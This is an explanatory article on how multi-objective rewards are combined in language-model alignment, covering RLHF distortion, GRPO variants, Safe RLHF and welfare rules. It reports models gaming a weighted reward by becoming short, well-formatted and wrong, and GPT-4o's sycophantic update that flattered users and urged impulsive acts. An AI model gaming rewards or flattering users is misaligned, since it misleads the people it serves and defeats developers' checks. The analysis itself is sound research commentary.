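A rule that violates an axiom may still choose good answers most of the time. Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose in the worst case. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the rule chooses, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it can achieve as little as half of that.

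Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for RLHF. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, in which the difference in utility is multiplied by η, the sharpness of people's choices. If η is near zero, people choose almost at random, and if it is large, they nearly always pick the answer they prefer. With unlimited comparisons, but only one from each person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

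D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The standard fit's distortion is at most D², or about η²/4. For large η it is also at least about η, twice the best possible. These figures assume that training has no penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the best possible rule | Upper bound for the standard fit |
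|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.595 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. When η is 4.595, a person who prefers an answer by 0.1 units chooses it 11 percentage points more often than chance, while a person whose preference is ten times as strong chooses it only 49 points more often than chance. D is the most that a weak preference can be overcounted per unit of utility relative to the strongest one.

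To see why no rule can do better, suppose about 19% of users get 1 unit of utility from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 units from each of the others. A's average utility is about 0.19, and every other answer's is about 0.08. But with η at 4.595, every comparison splits 50–50, because the few users who strongly prefer A exactly balance the many who slightly prefer the other answers, so no rule can identify A from the data. If there are many answers, any rule will usually choose one of the others and get less than half of the achievable average utility.

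The standard fit can do worse because it scores each answer by its results against an average opponent instead of comparing answers directly. The factor D can therefore enter twice, once for the chosen answer and once for the answer that should have been chosen. Nash learning, which trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in direct comparisons, attains the best possible bound.

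Limiting how far the system may drift from the original model can make the results of the standard fit much worse. Suppose most comparisons pit answers A and B against a third answer, C, which the original model almost never gives. The fit ranks A and B mainly by how they do against C. B may do slightly better because a tiny minority loves it, while A is mildly useful to nearly everyone. The drift penalty keeps the system from switching to C, so it picks B over A. Gölz and colleagues proved that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the developers choose which answers to pair in a correlated way, the distortion can be unlimited.

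The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between pairs of language models. Its top-ranked model need not be the most useful on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the ranking depends on which models are compared with each other.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, takes a more favorable view of RLHF, which its subtitle calls "a decent utilitarian aligner". It examines RLHF with clipping, which caps extreme rewards, and focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model gave before RLHF. That mismatch causes the trouble with answer C, so developers can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of answers that the model is likely to give.

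The bounds describe the worst population, not a typical one. If nearly everyone wants the same correct answer to a factual question, the standard fit will find it. Even in Shirali and colleagues' simulated test, where users disagreed about length, an ordinary reward model usually agreed with average utility. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every answer gave everyone 0.5 more units of utility, people would make the same choices, but the averages in the example would be 0.69 and 0.58, making the best answer only about 1.2 times as good as the others.

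With only one comparison from each person, however, a developer can't rule out the worst case, because a population indifferent between all the answers would produce the same 50–50 splits. The example also resembles a real situation, since advice about the Pell Grant is worth a lot to a few students and slightly annoys the rest.

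## What happens when a language model is trained on a weighted sum

A reward can rank finished answers acceptably and still train a model badly. Suppose a math tutor's answers earn one point each for being correct, following a required layout and staying short. An answer that does all three earns the maximum of 3 points, so a developer who only compares finished answers would find little wrong with the ranking. But a model in training starts with answers worth 1 or 2 points, and layout and length are much easier to learn than mathematics, so the total can rise quickly while the answers get worse.

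### A rising total and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded an example. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 10,000 math problems with three equally weighted rewards:

- Accuracy: 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0.
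- Format: 1 if the response consists only of a labeled reasoning section followed by a labeled answer section, otherwise 0.
- Length: 1 for up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), falling steadily to 0 at the maximum of 3,000.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by about 0.70 points, four times the 0.17 lost on accuracy. Soon the most common kind of response was short, correctly formatted and wrong. Such a response earns 2 points, twice as many as one that is correct but too long and badly formatted.

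Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a reward, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers. Here, each reward measured something the developers wanted, and the problem came from adding them up with fixed weights. No preference was missing from the sum, and accuracy had the same weight as the other two.

A correct answer could earn 3 points under the weighted sum, more than a short, wrong one. But as accuracy falls, the model has fewer correct answers to learn from. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and if all eight are wrong, the accuracy reward doesn't favor any of them. If every problem were equally hard, 91% of these groups would contain at least one correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, but only 53% would at 0.090.

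The team then tested the model on three sets of competition problems. It compared fixed weights with a method that adjusts the weights during training:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

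Training with fixed weights reduced the model's accuracy by a third. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy fell from 26% to 7%. Training with adaptive weights raised it to 32%.

Yet fixed weights lead 75.35 to 66.75 in the last column, which the paper uses as its overall score. This score is a plain average, so gains in format and length again make up for lost accuracy. Adaptive weights score higher only if accuracy counts for more than about 2.1 times as much as each of the other criteria. Most people who want a math problem solved would easily accept that ratio, but a developer whose software can't read badly formatted answers might not.

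The damage also depended on the model and the training algorithm. Fixed weights raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87, while adaptive weights raised it to 18.60. When the team trained Qwen with PPO, an older algorithm, the same fixed weights left accuracy at 54.34, close to where it started. In a third experiment, the rewards were a learned model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Adaptive weights improved Qwen's average score only from 78.92 to 79.50. The main results come from single runs, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

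### Weights that follow the lowest score

The adaptive method is called AMRP, for adaptive multi-reward projection. It raises the weight on any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. For a reward with recent average m, standard deviation s and recent change d, it calculates

priority = softplus(5(M − m)) × (1 + s/m) × softplus(−5d)

where M is the average of m over all the rewards. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. AMRP then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

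Suppose accuracy, format and length are all yes-or-no scores. Accuracy averages 0.1, the other two average 0.95 each, and none of these averages has changed lately. The formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the others about 0.07 each. A response that is short and well formatted but wrong now earns about 0.13 points, while one that is correct but neither short nor well formatted earns about 2.87.

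Fixed weights that favored accuracy helped less. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, average accuracy in the same tests was 45.92, still ten points below the base model. Under these weights, a correct response that fails on format and length scores only 1.5, the same as a wrong response that meets both.

AMRP's default settings gave the best average accuracy of the 12 combinations that Yuan and colleagues tried. All 12 beat fixed equal weights by a wide margin, but two scored slightly below the base model, so the benefit over fixed weights is more certain than the benefit over not training.

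The formula doesn't account for which reward matters most. It worked well in mathematics because the lowest reward was also the most important one. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for safety, clarity and humor, and the average rewards are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. The same calculation gives humor a weight of 2.87 and safety a weight of 0.07. If the safety reward then falls, its weight rises, but only after the model has started to give less safe answers. The company can multiply each priority by a fixed factor it chooses, but doubling the factor for safety raises its weight only to about 0.13.

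The formula also assumes that the scales are comparable, and if the scores were people's ratings, anyone could gain influence by rating everything low.

Still, adjusting the weights can sometimes improve every objective. Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from documents, with rewards for correctness and for citing sources. One response cited the right document and fluently described Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the answer, "Rob Davies". For the model Llama-3.1-8B, fixed weights produced scores of 37.42 for correctness and 81.00 for citations. Adaptive weights raised these to 65.72 and 85.39, so training with fixed weights had not reached the best trade-off, even as measured by those weights.

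### What normalizing a sum erases

Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one by having the model write several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. Each answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

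Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage.

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them first and then apply this formula to the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation then erases real differences. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, each is 0.5 from the average, and the standard deviation is about 0.71. If they are 0 and 2, both figures double, so the advantages stay the same:

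| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

An answer that meets both requirements therefore gets no more reinforcement than an answer that meets only one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing them discards information about how much each reward contributed to the total.

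The division can also cancel the weights. Suppose a developer lowers the weight on length to 0.25, and both answers to a problem are wrong but only one is short. The totals are 0 and 0.25, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, length has the same influence under GRPO whatever its weight.

This may partly explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The division can't be the whole cause, because the same thing happened with their own method, which applies the weights after dividing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. In a smaller model, the length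 reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than lowering its weight.

The GDPO method normalizes each reward separately within the group, then takes their weighted sum. It rescales the sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training steps larger. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed weighting rewards by their variance to keep any one reward from dominating.

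Normalizing separately restores lost detail, but it also favors whatever is rare in a group. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the two short ones 0.37 each (before the final rescaling), because only one answer is correct while two are short. On an easier problem, GDPO can favor a wrong answer instead. If two answers are correct but too long, one is wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long, the wrong but short answer gets 0.63 and the correct ones get 0.37 each.

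Some groups also remain uninformative. If every answer in a group is either correct and too long or wrong and short, and the two rewards have equal weights, the normalized rewards cancel and every answer gets an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give a group like this as an example of a difference that GDPO preserves.

The GDPO paper reports that the method usually did better than GRPO. One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A model trained with a simpler change, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, never learned the format.

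The results on AIME show how much of the improvement was a smaller loss:

| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Both methods made answers much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, exceeded 4,000 tokens in 85.6% of its answers before training, 2.1% after GRPO and 0.2% after GDPO. A developer who badly needs short answers might accept the lower accuracy.

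Later tests by other teams were less favorable to GDPO. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B for correctness and length. Average accuracy on six sets of math problems fell from 53.4% to 51.0% with GRPO and 50.9% with GDPO. PPO did worst, at 43.6%, although it had done much better than GRPO in the experiment by Yuan, Fan and colleagues, so none of the three algorithms is reliably safe with a weighted sum.

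### Where in training to combine

GRPO adds up the rewards, and GDPO adds up the advantages. A developer can combine the objectives later still, by first calculating a separate gradient for each one, meaning the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that objective fastest. The stage at which they are combined matters because training includes nonlinear steps, such as dividing by a standard deviation or limiting the size of an update. If every step before the final update were linear, the stage wouldn't matter, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.

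When advantages are combined, a minor objective can still outweigh a major one. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and 0.8 for length, the sum is 0.3, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, warns that this can happen under GDPO when safety is one of five rewards. A response with an advantage of −2 for a safety violation and 0.6 for each of the other four rewards has a total of 0.4.

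Yuan, Diao and colleagues designed a method called PAPO to prevent this. The developer names one objective as primary. When the two advantages have the same sign, PAPO adds them. When they conflict, it uses

A = P × (1 − tanh(|S| / |P|))

where P is the primary advantage and S is the secondary one, including its weight. The tanh function rises from 0 toward 1, so a conflicting secondary advantage can shrink the primary one but can't reverse its sign. In the example with the wrong answer, the result is about −0.04 instead of 0.3. In the Qwen3-8B tests, PAPO raised accuracy to 59.9%, and 87.6% of answers met the length limit, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. Correctness therefore didn't improve at the expense of length.

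Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, compared methods that combine objectives at different points. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to be useful and harmless and averaged its scores over three sets of prompts:

| What the method combines | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (GRPO) | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| Advantages (GDPO) | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Gradients, by adding them | 5.19 | 6.70 |
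| Gradients, by balancing them (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Most of the improvement in usefulness came from how the gradients were combined, and little from waiting. The usefulness and harmlessness gradients pointed in broadly compatible directions through most of training, so there was little conflict to resolve, but one could be much longer than the other and dominate their sum. ORPG moves the sum toward a direction in which the difference in length matters less. In one version, a gradient nine times as long as the other counts only three times as much in that direction. When the gradients do conflict, ORPG removes the conflicting parts. If one objective has priority, ORPG changes only the other objective's gradient.

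On math problems, GRPO, GDPO and a third method all left the model about five or six points less accurate than before training. ORPG made it about one point more accurate and shortened its answers by 19%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining later, because ORPG also calculates its advantages differently.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, ran a more controlled comparison, but with simulated humanoid robots instead of language models. A user could adjust five aspects of a robot's walk, such as arm swing and energy use. In one simulator, changing a weight affected the intended aspect about twice as much when rewards were combined as it did with methods that combine them later, but it also changed the other aspects about two and a half times as much. In a second simulator, the responses were similar, and combining later gave a wider range of good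 trade-offs. Combining later reduced unwanted side effects in both simulators, but no method was best on every measure.

GRPO also causes interference by applying one advantage to every token of a response. If a model solves a problem correctly but states far too little confidence in its answer, a low total reward discourages the correct solution along with the poor estimate. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective its own advantage and applies it only to the relevant part of the text. On math tasks where the model also had to estimate its uncertainty, this reduced the interference and performed about as well as a leading method that relies on a specially designed reward. Blockwise estimation works only when the objectives concern separate passages, which isn't true of qualities such as honesty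 or tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The language models in the main comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, and researchers could see every reward. In April 2025, OpenAI ran into what may have been a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

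OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. These signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. Adding the thumbs signal takes the candid answer from leading by 1 point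 to trailing by 0.5.

OpenAI knows firsthand what it added, what its tests found and why it released the update, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. It called the explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It published neither the weights nor an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, the other changes or their combination.

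Aggregation-induced reward hacking only partly explains this case. In the math experiment, the answers rewarded for correct formatting really were correctly formatted, whereas a thumbs-up is a less reliable sign of a good answer because, as OpenAI acknowledged, users' feedback can favor agreeable responses. A better rule for combining the signals might have limited the damage, but it wouldn't have corrected that bias. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

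The tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. Standard evaluations of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so a model that had learned to get approval could do well on them. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

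OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and to give users more control over the model's personality. In the biggest change, it committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good.

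## Formulas that limit what can be traded away

OpenAI's commitment to block a launch over deception, even when users like the model, sets a floor: a minimum that gains elsewhere can't make up for. Several other rules also limit compensation and still produce a single decision. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists constraints and distance from an ideal point among the methods researchers now use to combine rewards for language models, alongside fixed and adaptive weights. Most of these rules choose Balanced, which no weighted sum of the same scores can do:

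| Rule | Fast | Balanced | Guarded | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 19 | 12 | 13 | Fast |
| Usefulness plus speed, with a privacy floor of 3 | Excluded | 8 | 3 | Balanced |
| Privacy first | 0 | 4 | 10 | Guarded |
| Lowest score | 0 | 4 | 1 | Balanced |
| Product of the scores | 0 | 64 | 20 | Balanced |
| Sum of ln(1 + score) | 4.70 | 4.83 | 4.19 | Balanced |
| Largest shortfall from an ideal of (10, 9, 10), where smaller is better | 10 | 6 | 9 | Balanced |

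Each result depends on an assumption about thresholds, zero points or scales, and a small change in that assumption can make another policy win.

### A floor under one score

With a floor, the company maximizes usefulness plus speed among the policies that score at least 3 on privacy. Privacy above 3 does not add to a policy's total. If the total included privacy, Guarded would win 13 to 12, so the company has to decide both where to put the floor and what to maximize.

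The scores don't determine the right floor. With a floor of 5, only Guarded qualifies, and with a floor of 11, no policy does. A floor also treats nearly identical policies very differently. A policy with scores of (10, 9, 2.9) would lose to Balanced, although it is far better on two objectives and only 1.1 points worse on the third. A strict cutoff makes more sense when something changes at the threshold, as with a legal requirement.

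A floor can also have little effect when it is part of a larger sum. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a training reward that scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities. If a step scored below 0.5 on logic or factual accuracy, the lower of those two scores replaced the step's weighted average. The total reward was the average over all steps, plus three times the outcome score and half the format score. The floor had no measurable effect. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an answer has ten steps, failing on one step lowers the total by at most 0.1 points, which a slightly better outcome can offset. The paper's remedy was to remove the constraint from the sum and apply it to the final decision.

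### Turning a floor back into a weight

A company can strike a policy off a list of three, but it can't list every policy a neural network might learn. Training instead uses a formula that penalizes falling below the floor:

usefulness + speed + λ × (privacy − 3)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier and can't be negative. While training improves the policy, λ rises when privacy is below 3 and falls when it is above 3. So at any moment, the system is maximizing a weighted sum in which privacy has a weight of λ.

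The developer only has to set a minimum acceptable level of privacy, and training finds the weight λ needed to reach it. If someone rescored usefulness out of 1,000, λ would grow to compensate, whereas a fixed weight would stay the same. If the policy easily meets the minimum, λ falls toward zero and training concentrates on the other objectives.

But adjusting λ still can't make the system choose Balanced, because no weight can. Suppose λ changes at each step by a tenth of the gap between the privacy score and the floor. Then λ rises by 0.3 whenever the system uses Fast and falls by 0.7 whenever it uses Guarded. As a result, λ hovers around 1.6 and the system uses Fast about 70% of the time. Privacy averages 3, as required, but the requests handled by Fast get none.

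Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this method to make a language model both helpful and harmless. Labelers ranked answers separately on the two qualities and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The team fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the safety data, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for safe ones. Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the team limited the average:

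maximize the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a number that the developers choose to control how often harmful answers occur. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the rule for updating the multiplier:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost + d)

With α at 0.1 and λ at 1, λ rises to about 1.05 when the average cost is 0.5 above the limit, and falls to about 0.95 when it is 0.5 below.

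Human labelers judged 53.08% of the model Alpaca-7B's answers on a test set to be harmful before the three rounds of training, and 2.45% afterward. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the later rounds also added new attack prompts and new labels.

A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF. In a simple optimization problem, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would work just as well. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing λ during training, or from reaching a value that the team didn't test.

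A limit on the average cost still lets safe answers make up for harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is seriously harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls such a limit an "expected safety constraint" and defines an answer as safe only if its own cost is zero or less.

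Researchers have since proposed several changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. It also describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Even a strict constraint can't prevent a harm that the cost model fails to recognize.

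### Strict priority

A company that puts privacy first would choose the policy with the highest privacy score and look at the other scores only to break a tie. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes it as a ladder of requirements, where the higher ones must be met before the lower ones count. For example, an instruction to shut down takes priority over any other task, and a rule against killing takes priority over an order to take the car and fetch coffee.

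In practice, the lower-ranked objectives may never affect the choice. Guarded beats a policy with scores of (10, 10, 9.9), and if privacy scores have several decimal places, two policies will almost never tie on privacy. Similarly, every drive carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put minimizing that risk first would never drive to fetch the coffee.

A more workable version ignores further gains in the top objective once it is good enough. If the company first maximizes privacy up to a cap of 3 and then maximizes usefulness, Balanced and Guarded tie on privacy, and Balanced wins because it is more useful. This resembles a floor, but it still ranks the policies when none of them reaches 3.

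Strict priority violates continuity, one of the conditions for a scalar reward. Developers can imitate strict priority with a very large weight, but according to *LPPG-RL* (2025), this does not guarantee that the policy maintains the higher-priority objective. The paper's method searches for policy changes that respect the higher-priority objectives.

*SPA* (2025) calls it infeasible to optimize a language model fully for harmlessness before starting on helpfulness. Instead, it trains the model on pairs of answers and prefers one answer to the other when both measures support the choice.

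A formula meant to express priorities can reverse them. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. This is meant to keep secondary items from diluting the signal once an idea is nearly good enough. But as written, an idea that meets all nine items earns 5 points, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary items earns 7. Yuan and colleagues, whose PAPO method protects one primary objective, encourage developers to check that their hierarchy reflects the safety requirements they intend.

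### Maximizing the lowest score

The minimum ranks a policy by its lowest score, so gains on other scores can't make up for a loss on that one. If each score measures one person's welfare, the rule maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off.

Choosing the option with the highest minimum score can give one person complete control. Suppose a fourth user dislikes all the assistants and scores Fast 0.3, Balanced 0.2 and Guarded 0.4. The lowest scores are now 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so Guarded wins. Guarded would still win if a thousand other users shared Una's scores, even though each of them would lose 3 points and the fourth user would gain 0.2.

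Measurement errors can have the same effect. If ten scores should all be 5 but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest will average about 3.5. With a hundred scores, it will average about 2.5. A policy can look worse just because the company measured more things about it. *MINT* (2026), which uses the lower of two scores to select training examples, argues that the minimum is a meaningful measure of balance only because its two scores measure different qualities.

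Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the rule to groups of labelers. They began with an impossibility result about ordinary RLHF. If a policy is trained on one reward model for everybody, a group's reward falls short of what a policy trained for that group alone would achieve by at least

k × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart, and k depends on the training setup. For the same ε, the minimum shortfall is 1.8 times as large for a group with a 10% share as for one with a 50% share. The result assumes a linear reward. Maximizing the minimum can't remove every shortfall either, because one policy can't fully satisfy groups that want incompatible things, but it changes who bears the loss.

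The method works as follows:

1. Assign each labeler to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, refit each model to its own labelers, and repeat until the groups are stable.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy.
3. Train the policy on that group's reward for one step, then return to step 2.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 played labelers from two groups with different tastes, and the team trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model. As the ratio of group A to group B rose from 1:1 to 10:1, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on group B's choices fell from 70.4% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The team then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models with the original one by each group's standards:

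| Training | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward, 1:1 ratio | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 ratio | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Group B did 15 points better with MaxMin than with the lopsided single reward, and group A didn't lose. But Chakraborty and colleagues say the two groups were equally large when they fitted MaxMin's reward models, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 row, where group B's gain is 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

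Step 2 has another weakness. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change the differences between scores, so the model fits just as well. But it could stop that group from having the lowest average, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Multiplying the scores

The product of people's utilities is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require people's scores to be on a common scale. If Pia doubles her scores, the products double to 0, 128 and 40, and the ranking stays the same. The geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n scores, always gives the same ranking as the product.

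*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a 1979 proof by Kaneko and Nakamura that only the product satisfies four axioms: Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, equal treatment of everyone, and continuity. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) adds that the product satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favors transfers from someone better off to someone worse off.

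However, the product depends heavily on where zero is set. If the company adds 1 to every privacy score, the products become 90, 80 and 22, and Fast wins. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero privacy, or zero welfare. The rule also doesn't work with negative scores, since (−5, −5, 10) has a product of 250 and would beat Balanced. Ge and colleagues define Nash welfare as the average logarithm of utility, which exists only when every utility is above zero.

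A true zero on one objective also makes the product 0, whatever the other scores are. Fast therefore gets the same product as a policy that scores 0 on all three objectives. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with a welfare of 0 likewise reduces both the product and the minimum to 0, whatever everyone else gets. Its own method of allocating resources while protecting personal data therefore uses a sum, which is less sensitive to any one person's data.

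Developers already train models with rewards that multiply scores. *GTAlign* (2025) rewards an assistant with √(U × L), where U measures the user's welfare and L measures the model's, so the reward is zero if either is zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to design molecules, uses the geometric mean or a smoothed minimum to avoid "implicit sacrifice", its term for letting a molecule's strong properties make up for weak ones.

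### Curving the scores before adding them

Maximizing the product of the scores is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Like the square root, the logarithm is concave, meaning its curve flattens as the score rises, so an extra point of privacy is worth more to someone who has little of it.

A single parameter can control how far this goes. For n scores, the power mean is

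M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls to 0, and the minimum as p falls to minus infinity. Balanced has a power mean of 4 at every p, because all its scores are 4. Fast has 6.33 when p is 1, 4.22 when p is 0.5, and 3.44 when p is 0.4. The company's choice changes from Fast to Balanced when p falls below about 0.47, and the company can't determine the right p from the scores alone.

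Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted a softer rule than the minimum to avoid what they call "decision paralysis". Suppose an assistant has 50 objectives, doing nothing scores 0 on all of them, and each possible action has a 5% chance of slightly harming any given objective. About 92% of actions will then harm at least one objective, so the minimum will usually favor doing nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest asking a human when a curved rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would choose and no other plan is usable.

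Their most successful rule adds up

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

This flattens gains and magnifies losses. If Fast scored −5 on privacy, that score alone would contribute about −147 and put Fast last.

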